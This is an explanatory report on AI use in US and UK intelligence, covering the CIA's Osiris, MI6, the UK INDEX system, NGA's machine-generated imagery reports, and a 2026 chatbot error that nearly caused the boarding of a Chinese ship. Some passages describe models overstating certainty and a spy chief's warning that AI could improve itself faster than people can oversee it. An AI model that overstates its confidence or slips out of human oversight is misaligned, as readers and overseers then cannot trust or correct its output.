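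By May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris. Mulchandani called it "an absolute home run" and said that no open-source analyst could read everything that came in. He also compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" who is sometimes original and sometimes wrong. Such errors are tolerable when the tool is used for brainstorming but worrying when it is used to summarise. Neither he nor Ewbank gave an error rate for Osiris or said how often analysts opened the sources it cited.

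### Who checked the summaries

Osiris almost certainly gave analysts text that no one had read first. The chatbot replied within moments to thousands of users, so an editor could not have approved each reply. Someone could have checked the summaries that Osiris prepared in advance, but no public description of the system mentions an editor. By 2024, a CIA system was probably sending unreviewed, machine-written text to readers in other agencies.

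If that text counted as an intelligence report, the 2026 report was not the CIA's first written by AI, but the agency evidently did not count it. Ewbank wrote that Osiris "does not produce analytic products" and only helps specialists make sense of large amounts of material. The specialist who reads its output is also the first reviewer, so at least one trained person should see any error before it reaches a policymaker.

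The distinction is reasonable, but it depends more on how people use the text than on the text itself. A paragraph on an analyst's screen is a research aid, but the same paragraph would be a report if the CIA gave it a title and sent it to the White House. The two uses were also close in practice, because Nixon's unit makes its own analytic products from open sources, as Pulju recorded. At the June 2024 discussion, Emily Harding, a former CIA official, argued for greater use of tools like Osiris to summarise, translate and disseminate open-source data, but no public evidence shows that Osiris was already sending summaries to policymakers.

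People and software divided the five steps roughly as follows.

| Step | Who did it with Osiris |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | the analyst, when using the chatbot; unknown for summaries prepared in advance |
| Choosing the inputs | people built the collection and experts guided the system; AI sorted the material |
| Drafting | language models |
| Reviewing | the analyst, after receiving the text |
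| Releasing | software delivered the text to the analyst; people released any finished product that drew on it |

People also still judged the sources. Mulchandani said that weighing the importance of incoming information, and of the people who provide it, takes a great deal of human judgment, and that the CIA did not have machines replicate it. The officers who knew an agent judged how good his record was and whether he had access to procurement papers.

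### From open sources to secret ones

In May 2024 Mulchandani would not say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks. In April 2025 Lakshmi Raman, the agency's AI chief, said it had put generative AI tools on its top secret systems for summarising, searching and developing ideas (Washington Times, 2025). The tools also helped analysts generate "counter-assumptions" to their own arguments.

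A tool on those systems could, in principle, read the agent's report on the 400 trucks together with the press article. If an analyst asked for a counter-assumption, it might suggest that the army is only replacing old vehicles. It might not have access to all the CIA's data. Mulchandani had said that the agency keeps many sets of data apart for legal reasons rather than security, and that connecting them legally was a challenge.

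Raman did not list writing a report among the uses. That fits Ellis's claim that the CIA's AI-written report was a first, since the report probably dates from late 2025 or early 2026. Raman expected AI assistants to help analysts go through reporting from thousands of sources, with people remaining involved. The CIA also had staff whose job was to plan for such changes. An AI strategist and a digital intelligence strategist from its digital innovation directorate contributed to the December 2025 issue of its *Studies in Intelligence*.

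The CIA had also built a chatbot tool that let analysts talk to simulated foreign presidents and prime ministers, The New York Times reported in January 2025. This might help an analyst see a decision from the leader's side. But an analyst who asked a simulated president about the trucks would get a plausible answer and no new information about them.

Malphurs's article of June 2026 is a rare public example of a CIA officer using a model to draft a text and explaining the process. He chose the question and gave the model Becker's article. The model compared the old argument with the current one and drafted an essay. He then worked through the structure, tone and evidence with the model, rejected wording that seemed wrong, reviewed the result closely and edited it by hand. The article ends with a note that he used AI as a drafting aid.

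Malphurs found the model quick and useful but thought it needed supervision, because it made everything sound slightly more complete than it was and was "more comfortable sounding authoritative than admitting uncertainty". That habit is a fault of style in an essay about computers in 1960, but it would overstate the evidence in an assessment of the trucks.

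## MI6 and British intelligence: AI use by 2024

Semafor called the CIA's AI-written report the first by anyone, a claim that also covers other countries' agencies. One of the CIA's closest partners is MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, formally the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS). Both services were using AI by 2024, according to a Financial Times article of 7 September 2024 by their chiefs at the time, Bill Burns of the CIA and Richard Moore of MI6. The BBC's *World order 'under threat not seen since Cold War'* described it as the first joint article by heads of the two services. Most of the article was about Russia, China and the Middle East, and only two sentences described how the services used AI.

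### The uses that Burns and Moore named

In *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead*, Burns and Moore (2024) wrote that the CIA and MI6 were using AI, including generative AI, to summarise material, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. They were also training AI to "red team" their own operations.

A language model could write a one-page summary of forty pages of notes on a conversation with the agent in the procurement office, and colleagues might then read the summary instead of the notes.

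Ideation means coming up with ideas. An officer could ask who else in the country would know about the 400 trucks, and the model might list the army's transport planners, the finance ministry and the manufacturer. A poor suggestion does little harm because the officer can ignore it.

Software finds key information by searching many messages or records and picking out the few that matter. The officer reads the originals, so the software cannot misstate them, but the officer does not see what it left out.

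A red team plays the opponent to find weaknesses on its own side. Before a case officer meets an agent, software might combine phone locations, hotel bookings and camera footage, as a hostile service would, to see whether the data link the two. The result is a warning to change the plan, not an intelligence report. Burns and Moore wrote that they were "training" AI for this, so it may still have been in development.

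The two chiefs did not mention AI writing whole reports. Their list of uses seems to be a set of examples, so it doesn't rule such reports out, but it is no evidence that either service had produced one by then. They wrote as "we" and did not attribute any of the uses to one service. Osiris is separate evidence that the CIA used AI for summaries. For MI6, the article contains only the chiefs' own statements and does not name a system or give the number of users or an error rate.

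### What Moore said in Prague

In *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, Moore (2023) told an audience in Prague that AI served to "augment – but not replace" human judgment when his officers tried to predict people's behaviour. He said they were also combining AI with bulk data (very large datasets) to identify and disrupt the flow of weapons to Russia.

The first of these goes further than summarising. An officer has to judge whether a procurement clerk will agree to talk or will report the approach to his superiors, and there is no original text to check a prediction against. The software adds to the officer's judgment if the officer makes an estimate before consulting it, but if the officer sees its answer first, automation bias may cause that answer to replace the officer's judgment without anyone having decided that it should. Moore did not say which order his teams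 followed.

In the second example, AI helped officers find something to act on, such as a shipment to stop. Moore did not mention generative AI in Prague, so both examples could have involved older kinds of machine learning that sort or predict but don't generate text. The 2024 article was more explicit about generative AI but named different tasks.

Moore also argued that AI would make human agents more valuable, because as software collects everything in open sources, the secrets it can't reach become worth more. He said agents can also "identify new questions we didn't know to ask". The procurement clerk, asked about trucks, might mention that the ministry has also rented barns near the border. This raises a new question that would be hard to find with a program limited to existing documents.

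As the head of a service that recruits agents, Moore had an obvious interest in this argument. But he also conceded that digital tools might one day predict human behaviour better than people can. If that happens, "augment but not replace" will be harder to defend for predictions, because an officer who overrules the more accurate tool will usually be wrong. Moore's remaining claim, that people will still confide only in other people, concerns how MI6 obtains secrets and doesn't settle whether people or AI will write them up.

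### The bodies that assess intelligence

The CIA both collects secrets and writes finished intelligence, whereas Britain divides this work between organisations. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) described the agencies, including MI6 and the communications agency GCHQ, as collectors. Assessment bodies combine the agencies' reports with other sources and write judgments for ministers and senior officials. One of these bodies is the Joint Intelligence Organisation in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

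If MI6 handled the agent's account of the 400 trucks, it would therefore pass on a raw report, and an analyst elsewhere would assess whether the army was about to move. An AI-written report from MI6 would most likely be raw, while one from the Joint Intelligence Organisation would be finished. AI could also affect the same assessment twice if MI6 used it to condense the agent's account and the analyst then used it to condense MI6's report. Hughes and colleagues warned that errors can build up when one model works on another's output.

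### INDEX, a search system for analysts

The best-documented British system is the Information and Data Exchange (INDEX), a shared service for intelligence assessment that the Cabinet Office began work on in 2021. It was meant to help analysts, who had to search for reports stored across many departments, often under time pressure. The contractor, a company named PUBLIC, interviewed analysts and identified six types of user and more than 100 needs. PUBLIC's *Introducing INDEX* (2021) listed better searching of the government's own analysis as the first priority, with outside sources to follow. The plan also included machine learning to enhance the basic service. PUBLIC, which designed INDEX with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, says the service went live in 2023.

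The Cabinet Office's *Privacy Notice for the Information and Data Exchange* (2023) describes INDEX, a secure service for people who write or read national security reporting. It holds assessments by British and allied governments and commercial sources that are normally behind a paywall. The notice doesn't mention AI, but by mid-2023 INDEX could extract and summarise the core information in documents using natural language processing, a general term for software that handles human language.

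That term could mean that the software copied the most important sentences, as the US Army's experimental system did in 1960, or that it wrote new ones, as Osiris does, which can introduce invented claims. Neither PUBLIC nor the Cabinet Office explains which method INDEX used. In either case, the software helped analysts choose and read source material, and people wrote the assessments.

INDEX also differs from Osiris in what it searches. Much of its content is finished intelligence, in which someone has already made a judgment, so a summary can count the same evidence twice. For example, an American and a British assessment might both rely on the same procurement clerk to conclude that an army will move north, and a summary might present them as two sources in agreement.

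The other problem is that British and American analysts use the same words for different probabilities. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, set out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office that the government created after an inquiry into the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons. On the Yardstick "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent, while on the US scale it covers 20 to 45 percent. An American analyst who puts the chance of a troop movement at 42 percent would write "unlikely", but a British analyst would write "realistic possibility". A summary that copies the American word would give a British reader the wrong estimate, and a reviewer who compared it with the original would find no mistake.

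Sir Simon Gass retired in 2023 as chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior British body for intelligence assessment. That year he said of AI that "we're in the foothills of this".

### Whether to tell readers that AI contributed

The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the study by Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute to find out when and how analysts should tell decision-makers that AI had contributed to an assessment. The researchers spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups. In January 2024 they also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election using invented output from a plausible AI classifier, a program that sorts items into categories.

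The officials examined the AI's output much more closely than they would other kinds of intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret before taking serious action. In the truck case, they might accept that software had spotted new vehicle parks but would want an agent or an intercepted message before believing that an invasion was the reason. One official said, "I know so little about AI", and did not feel confident enough to decide anything. The study acknowledged that its sixteen participants may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching them. It also took place when officials had much less experience of AI than they have now.

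The study did not recommend labelling every use of AI. If AI only helped to corroborate a source, its role might be too small to mention. Some participants also worried that details about a tool could lead readers to give it too much weight. Readers had more reason to know about AI use when it was crucial to a judgment, because an error in its output could invalidate the whole assessment. Most participants thought a simple statement that AI had been used would usually be enough, because the analyst remains responsible for checking the tool and allowing for its faults.

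Hughes and colleagues proposed a way to do that. The analyst would start with technical measures, such as how many of the sites the software marks as vehicle parks really are, and how many vehicle parks it misses. The analyst would reduce these to ratings for accuracy and consistency over time, then combine those into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would influence the choice of a word such as "likely" and the statement of confidence beside it. A minister would see only the word and the statement, though a technical annex could give more detail.

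The method suits a program that sorts images, because someone can count its errors. It is harder to apply to a language model's paragraph on a government's intentions, which may contain a dozen claims of different kinds, and nobody may ever learn whether the main one was right. The study's definition of AI included language models, but its exercise did not test how officials react to text that a language model had written.

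Hughes and colleagues also saw risks in avoiding AI. British standards require analysts to consider all available and relevant information, so an analyst who refuses a tool that finds more of it may be failing to meet them. But checking the tool's output by hand could use up all the time it had saved. They also said that relying solely on an AI system whose workings people cannot interpret would conflict with the principles of rigour and openness about sources.

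They asked PHIA for formal guidance on when to disclose the use of AI and in what terms. *Alan Turing Institute*, the UK government's news story on the study, quoted Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden as saying that ministers would "carefully consider" its findings.

Eleven months later, PHIA (2025) published its Common Analytical Standards, which do not mention AI. The closest provision is that analysts should record any methods or techniques they use and "may make reference to them in the product". An analyst who used a model to draft the truck assessment should therefore record this for auditors, if drafting counts as a method, but could decide not to tell the minister. Individual assessment bodies may expand on the standards, and some could have stricter, unpublished rules on AI.

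### British statements in 2025 and 2026

Blaise Metreweli, who succeeded Moore in 2025, had studied AI and had previously been "Q", the MI6 officer responsible for technology. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* (2025), she repeated Moore's formula almost exactly, saying that MI6 would use AI "to augment, not replace, our human skills". She wanted officers to be as fluent in Python, a programming language, as in foreign languages. This would help them build and test tools, although reading a language model's code does not explain why the model wrote "likely" in a particular sentence.

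She also said that "only people can decide which path to follow". Under that principle, a machine could still write the text that people read before they decide.

Moore, by then retired, spoke at the April 2026 summit where Ellis disclosed the CIA's AI-written report. According to SCSP's summary, he said AI shortens the time needed to pick up information on a battlefield and act on it.

On 5 December 2026, Metreweli spoke at the Doha Forum in Qatar, only her second public remarks as chief, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). She described MI6 as an early adopter of AI but spoke mainly about its dangers, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). She warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves faster than people could oversee them, and that rogue actors might use AI to develop weapons. She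 urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and to keep people involved in all key decisions but, like Ellis in April, seems not to have specified which decisions are key.

Neither Moore in his Prague speech nor Metreweli in her 2025 speech disclosed a British report written by AI alone. PHIA's published standards and the press coverage from Doha don't mention one either. A British body may still have produced one. Hughes and colleagues wrote that an unclassified study could not discuss the assessment bodies' progress with AI, and the CIA's report became public through a single remark in a speech.

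## Machine-generated reports from the US satellite-imagery agency, 2025

The closest known precedent for the CIA's AI-written report came from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has about 16,000 staff and produces intelligence from satellite images and other location data. In June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said NGA was sending out intelligence that "has not been touched by human hands". He was speaking at an AI exposition run by SCSP, the nonprofit whose summit Ellis addressed ten months later.

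According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth said that NGA puts a standard frame with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" around each AI-generated product. He suggested that no other US intelligence agency routinely labelled its products this way. He wanted military commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to know what they were looking at, so that they could weigh the risk and ask questions. Breaking Defense inferred that the products already circulated at that level, which is the natural reading, though Whitworth did not mention any particular report that the president had received.

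### The label and its matrix

Whitworth called the products "100 percent machine-generated", but his description of their label suggests that some were not. The label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine did the dissemination or the "exploitation" (the agencies' word for analysing an image). The matrix would be unnecessary if machines always did both.

An NGA spokesperson would not release a picture of the label or its full wording. Going by Whitworth's description, a report on the vehicle parks near the northern border could carry the label in three cases.

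| Image analysis | Release | How NGA might make the report |
|---|---|---|
| machine | machine | software counts the trucks and sends the count to readers |
| machine | person | software counts the trucks, and an analyst decides to send the count |
| person | machine | an analyst counts the trucks, and software sends the count |

Only the first case fits the phrase "no human hands". Whitworth did not say what share of the labelled products it accounts for.

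The spokesperson said software also writes the label, using information included in the product. That makes it practical to label every product, but the label can only be as accurate as the records it is based on. If an analyst corrects the count of trucks and the system doesn't log the correction, the label will still attribute the analysis to a machine.

Whitworth didn't mention anything in the matrix about accuracy. A commander who learns that software counted the trucks would also want to know whether it usually misses one in a hundred or one in five. The label can also get lost, because a CIA analyst who uses NGA's count in the truck assessment will write a new sentence about it, leaving the frame on NGA's product. The official who reads the assessment won't find out that the count came from a machine unless the analyst mentions it.

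### From image to report

The process starts with NGA's analysts, because the software has to learn from examples. When an analyst identifies an object in an image, NGA records the identification as a label that a model can learn from, Whitworth explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*. Some of these analysts have done the work for thirty or forty years. A news item on NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page describes plans to spend more than $700 million on labelling.

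NGA then runs new images through the trained model, a step called inference, to produce what the agency calls detections. The objects can be extremely small. Whitworth said a traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the camera's view at an airport gate, whereas NGA looks for things that take up "two one hundred thousandths of a percent" of an image, a figure he had blurred on purpose. An image covering a square 15 kilometres on each side, with pixels half a metre across, would have 900 million pixels. An object of the size he described would occupy 180 of them, about as much ground as two parked trucks.

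In most computer-vision systems, a detection consists of a box around the object, a category such as "heavy truck", and a score for how strongly the pixels match that category. A score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten such detections are correct only if the developers have tested the model and adjusted its scores to make that true. Developers also choose a threshold, the score above which a detection counts. At a vehicle park with 50 trucks, a low threshold might pick up 46 of them along with 15 farm sheds, and the report would give 61 trucks. A high threshold might pick up 38 trucks and two sheds, for a report of 40. An engineer's choice of threshold months earlier therefore affects the count, even when no person is involved in producing it on the day.

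NGA has not explained how a detection becomes a written product. The simplest method would be to fill a template with the category, the count, the place and the time. Whitworth used the word "template" for something else, the frame with the label on it, which could surround an annotated image, a table or several paragraphs of text.

| Step | What NGA has confirmed | What is likely but unconfirmed |
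|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | nothing specific to these products | a person orders regular checks of a site |
| Choosing the inputs | collection managers direct satellites around the clock | software takes each new image of the site |
| Drafting | software detects objects and writes the label | software puts the detections into fixed wording |
| Reviewing | no person touches the fully automatic products | software holds back detections with low scores |
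| Releasing | software disseminates some products | it sends them to a list of readers that people drew up |

NGA also reviews some models before they go into use. In a pilot scheme that NGA (2024) announced, it evaluates how developers built and tested a model, and whether those methods are robust. By May 2025 it had accredited two models, one for its own use and one from another intelligence agency, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). Whitworth did not connect the scheme to the machine-generated products. The scheme could do part of a reviewer's job in advance, such as finding that a model often mistakes sheds for trucks, but it can't catch errors caused by conditions on a particular day, such as snow covering half a vehicle park.

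### Maven

Breaking Defense described the machine-generated products as the latest stage of work that began with Project Maven. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because drones and satellites were producing far more video and images than its analysts could look at. Software would go through the material first and point people to what mattered. Maven was in operational use by early 2018, and NGA took over the part that deals with images in January 2023. The Pentagon's AI office ran Maven Smart System, a related system for sharing military data. A March 2026 memo gave that office full oversight of the system, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

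By May 2025, NGA's version had 20,000 active users across the armed services. Most use its detections as a starting point for their own work, much as CIA analysts use summaries from Osiris. NGA went further with the machine-generated products, which it distributed as intelligence in their own right.

### When a person has to check

At the June event Whitworth also said that a person may need to double-check the model's output in "a situation like targeting, like warning, like the safety of navigation". These situations cover nearly everything NGA does. He had told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the three words to remember about NGA's mission were targeting, warning and safety, and he said much the same in his May 2025 speech.

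Whitworth was cautious about targeting because an officer about to approve a strike relies on NGA to tell a military truck from a civilian one. He said the quality of the models affected whether there might be "some sort of apology on behalf of our nation" (Whitworth, 2024).

The reports NGA can most safely send out unchecked are routine updates on places where nothing urgent seems to be happening, such as a weekly count of trucks at a depot near a border. But if the count jumps from its usual 40 to 300, the routine update becomes a warning. The system would have to recognise the change and hold the report for an analyst, whose check would delay the report readers most need quickly. Whitworth said only that a person "may" have to check, which leaves NGA free to decide case by case.

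### Volumes, accuracy and errors

In May 2025 Whitworth said NGA's software produced "millions of detects" a day. Two million detections a day with a 1% error rate would mean 20,000 errors a day, far too many for analysts to find by hand. Most detections presumably never appear in a report, and Whitworth didn't say how many machine-generated products there were.

His other figures measure output more than accuracy. Computer vision had helped analysts go through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. NGA's key publications for cabinet-level readers had increased nearly eightfold in three years, but Whitworth attributed the increase to world events. Automation had a clearer effect on mapmaking. NGA made 7,500 maps of Latin America in about eight weeks, and Whitworth said a map that used to take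 about two months could now be ready in 20 minutes.

NGA writes that Maven has helped military commands, and that the objective is for its models to "meet or exceed" human performance. The page doesn't make clear whether the models have reached that level, and it gives no test results. Whitworth did give one error figure for a different task, saying that NGA's maritime safety office was sorting 1,100 automated messages a day with 35 percent fewer data-entry errors than before. That figure can't be applied to image recognition, because sorting text messages about hazards at sea is very different from recognising a truck in 180 pixels.

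Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who took over from Whitworth in November 2025, testified to a House subcommittee on 16 April 2026, a week after Ellis's speech. In *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, Bredenkamp (2026) said NGA expected its data volume to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. She said analysts use computer vision to detect objects automatically, which lets them "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence". In her description, people do the two jobs that Whitworth's matrix sometimes assigned to machines. Her short statement is mostly about the budget and doesn't mention the machine-generated products or any errors.

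She returned to the subject in May, when she announced a plan to make NGA an "AI first organization". She said people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" and that asking what an image actually means takes irreplaceable human expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). In June, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's operations chief, described the same order of work, with MeriTalk quoting him as saying that an analyst first runs computer vision on a new image and then works out "what it means".

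NGA may have become more cautious after Whitworth left, but it is at least as likely that both descriptions were true all along, because an agency can send out simple counts automatically while its analysts write everything else.

### Generative AI at NGA

NGA was working on combining computer vision with language models before Whitworth left. In his May 2025 speech, he said the agency was starting to train the best commercial models on its own past reports. It was also running at least three tests of multimodal models, which handle both images and text and can describe in words what computer vision finds. A multimodal model trained on those reports could analyze an image of the vehicle park and write a paragraph in the style of an NGA analyst.

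Around the same time, NGA called human oversight essential in an article on its plans to introduce generative AI. Its first chief AI officer, Mark Munsell, told DefenseScoop to expect "a lot more energy" in putting generative AI into analysts' work. In another interview, DefenseScoop described NGA's trials of language models as cautious.

Bredenkamp's 2026 plan is supposed to cover AI in every part of intelligence work. In the published accounts of their remarks, neither she nor Baker said whether a language model now drafts any of NGA's reports. If one does, fixed wording no longer protects those reports against invented claims.

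### Image reporting and written analysis

NGA's products probably came first. Ten months before Ellis spoke, Whitworth described them as common enough to need a standard label. The CIA's AI-written report may also date from 2025, but if so, probably from late in the year. The evidence that no people were involved is also much stronger for NGA, because its own director said so on the record, while the evidence for the CIA's report comes from journalists' paraphrases. NGA's products don't contradict Ellis's claim, which was only about the CIA. Semafor's claim that no agency had done this before is wrong, unless an automatic report on an image doesn't count as an intelligence report.

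The agency's machine-generated reports arguably should not count as AI-written intelligence reports. A line such as "38 heavy trucks at the northern depot, 12 more than on Monday" resembles a raw report, and anyone with the images can check the count. A language model asked about the same trucks could go on to forecast a move north, which no image could confirm.

Naming an object in an image already takes some judgment, so the difference is smaller than it looks. A long vehicle under a tarpaulin could be carrying timber or a missile, and the category that the software picks may matter more to a reader than a page of analysis. NGA also has a programme called ASPEN to modernise the production of intelligence from images, which is meant to learn what normal activity at a site looks like and to anticipate events. Software could use a template, without any language model, to report either a comparison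 that anyone could check, such as "three times the usual number of trucks", or a forecast, such as "preparing to depart".

How far the CIA went beyond NGA depends on what kind of report its AI wrote. If the AI condensed a case officer's notes on the 400 trucks, both agencies would have automated the reporting of a single source. NGA would have automated more of the process, because a CIA officer had to meet the agent and write the notes. The CIA's model would still have had more freedom in its wording, and so more ways to distort the account. But if the AI weighed the agent's story against satellite images and the local press and wrote a key judgment, it did the work that Bredenkamp said only people could do.

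NGA has also not published an example of a machine-generated product, so the claim that its reports use fixed wording is an inference from how such software usually works. A blank copy of the template would show whether it has gaps for numbers or room for paragraphs, without revealing any locations.

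## The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026

Whitworth said a person may have to check NGA's machine-generated products when they concern targeting or warning. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an analyst elsewhere in the US military used a chatbot to produce a report of that kind. The report was wrong and nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

CNN disclosed the case on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the false report, which circulated across the military, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Officials called off an operation when they discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. This was a military report with no known connection to the CIA's AI-written report.

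### What CNN's sources described

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). This headquarters in Hawaii runs special operations forces in the Pacific. A different headquarters, Central Command, is responsible for the Middle East, so the people who prepared to act on the report probably didn't work alongside the analyst and may have had little information beyond the report itself.

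The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), published on the shipping news site gCaptain, the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was connected to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put this conclusion into the usual format of a military intelligence report.

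CNN relied on anonymous sources, and the other accounts retell its article, so they don't confirm it independently. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprinted a long passage that gives the number of sources behind each detail.

| Detail | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| the military planned to intercept the ship | four |
| armed personnel were preparing to board it | two of the four |
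| military planes were in the air | one of those two, and one other |
| the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | one |

The retellings differ on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. According to CNN, "officials dug deeper" into the analyst's report just before the planned operation. CNN's passage does not name the officials or explain why they looked again. It is therefore unclear whether the military always rereads the underlying intelligence before it boards a ship, in which case a safeguard worked very late, or was lucky that one officer happened to have doubts.

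It is also unclear in what sense the report was false, because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. US forces never boarded it, so the officials probably reached their conclusion by rereading the evidence. They may have found that the manifest listed something harmless, or only that nothing in the manifest or the intercepts supported the nuclear claim. A lack of evidence would be enough reason to call off the boarding without proving that the cargo was harmless.

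The remark about almost starting a war is one person's estimate. CNN wrote more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked escalating into an armed conflict. In November 2025, US special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean, removed Chinese-made parts that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile programme, and let the ship go. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a post on an advocacy blog, recounts the Wall Street Journal's report of that operation. No war followed, but boarding a Chinese ship by mistake while fighting Iran would have been more provocative. The November seizure may also have made the false report easier to believe, because a similar claim had held up a few months earlier.

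### Where the error entered

The wording of the question, which the analyst or a superior chose, could have caused the error. Language models' answers tend to follow suggestions in the question, so asking a chatbot whether a cargo could be for a nuclear weapons programme will produce more answers about nuclear weapons than asking what the cargo is. Nobody has published the exchange, so Brittiney V's theory that the model was biased towards the most dramatic story available is a guess.

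The analyst and the chatbot both helped choose the inputs. The analyst had the intelligence on the manifest, and the chatbot drew on other material. No account describes the manifest or the intercepts as wrong. The chatbot could still have retrieved records about another ship with a similar name, but CNN's sources blamed how it identified the cargo. The chatbot therefore most likely drew a wrong inference from sound material.

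The manifest's real contents are not public, but suppose it listed vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants use. The chatbot might have invented an intercepted message about a weapons programme. People usually call this a hallucination, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* uses that word for the case. Or the chatbot might have cited only real pumps and real messages but overstated what they meant. A reviewer can catch an invented message by searching for it, but an overstated conclusion is harder to catch because every fact behind it is correct.

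Using AI to format the findings may have done as much damage as the wrong answer. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers know that an answer in a chat window came from a chatbot, but the same answer in a standard report looks as if a trained analyst worked it out and a supervisor read it. Reformatting could also have removed a qualifier such as "possibly" from the chatbot's first answer, much as the model that drafted Malphurs's essay tended to obscure uncertainty.

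The analyst had the first chance to catch the error and had intelligence on the manifest to compare with the answer. It is unknown whether the analyst made the comparison or whether a supervisor read the report before it went out. Either automation bias or a wartime deadline would explain why the analyst accepted the answer.

Officials learned that AI had helped generate the report only when they examined it closely, so it probably had no label like NGA's, or none that its readers noticed. A label would have given them a reason to ask how the chatbot had reached its conclusion. Endnotes like those ODNI's Directive 206 requires would have been more useful, because readers could have followed them to the manifest.

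The report was released, and commanders began preparing to board the ship, before anyone had gone back to the sources. How long this took is not public. The fast release made the error more dangerous, but the error began with the chatbot's answer to the analyst's question and spread because nobody checked that answer well enough.

A person asked the question behind the false report, accepted the answer and sent it on, so Semafor's phrase for the CIA's report, "written without human involvement", would not fit this one. McCool's rule against sending unrefined output to policymakers might not have prevented the mistake, because AI had refined this output in the sense of tidying it into a proper report.

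### Responses from Washington and Beijing

Neither the Pentagon nor the analyst's command answered CNN's request for comment, according to Schuler. A day later, *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, noted that US officials had still not responded and that the ship remained unnamed.

On 24 September a reporter asked China's defence ministry about American media reports that the US military was using AI widely in its operations. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that people must direct military uses of AI and that weapons systems must always be under human control, according to Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026). In Sina Finance's account, neither the question nor the answer mentioned the ship. Xi Jinping was due in Washington that day and was expected to discuss AI with Donald Trump during his visit, so the ministry may have preferred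 to give a general answer.

### Whether AI was to blame

CNN presented the case as a warning about using a new and poorly understood technology in a war. According to Global Times, many social media users disagreed and thought the US military was blaming AI for existing weaknesses in its intelligence analysis.

The best evidence that AI was to blame is that the false claim came from the chatbot. No account mentions anyone suspecting a nuclear cargo beforehand. Without the chatbot, the analyst might have read the manifest, found nothing unusual and written no report. AI also let one person turn a question into a finished-looking report with little effort. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said, as quoted by Brittiney V.

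The error may not have been an isolated case. The Maritime Executive wrote that CNN's sources knew of comparable earlier errors, but it did not describe them or say how many there were. A few such errors in thousands of AI-aided reports would be a much lower error rate than a few in twenty.

The Pentagon was also encouraging its staff to use these tools. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". According to a memo announcing the strategy, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, three million civilian and military staff would get leading AI models at all classification levels. It is not known whether the analyst's chatbot, which misread the cargo, came from this programme. According to Brittiney V, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools in general were "mostly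 just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

Access to AI grew faster than the checking of its output. The Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable and reliable, and its staff to exercise appropriate judgment when using it. But Schuler reported, citing CNN, that military and intelligence organisations used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produced. An analyst could therefore follow the principles in good faith and still have no instruction to open the manifest before sending the report.

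One argument for blaming the checking is that people made similar errors before chatbots existed. Global Times cited the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was based on false intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, and the US bombing of the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, which was based on evidence that later proved very weak. As a Chinese state newspaper, it has an obvious interest in recalling these failures, but they did happen. A closer precedent is the 1993 case of the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship that the US accused of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none.

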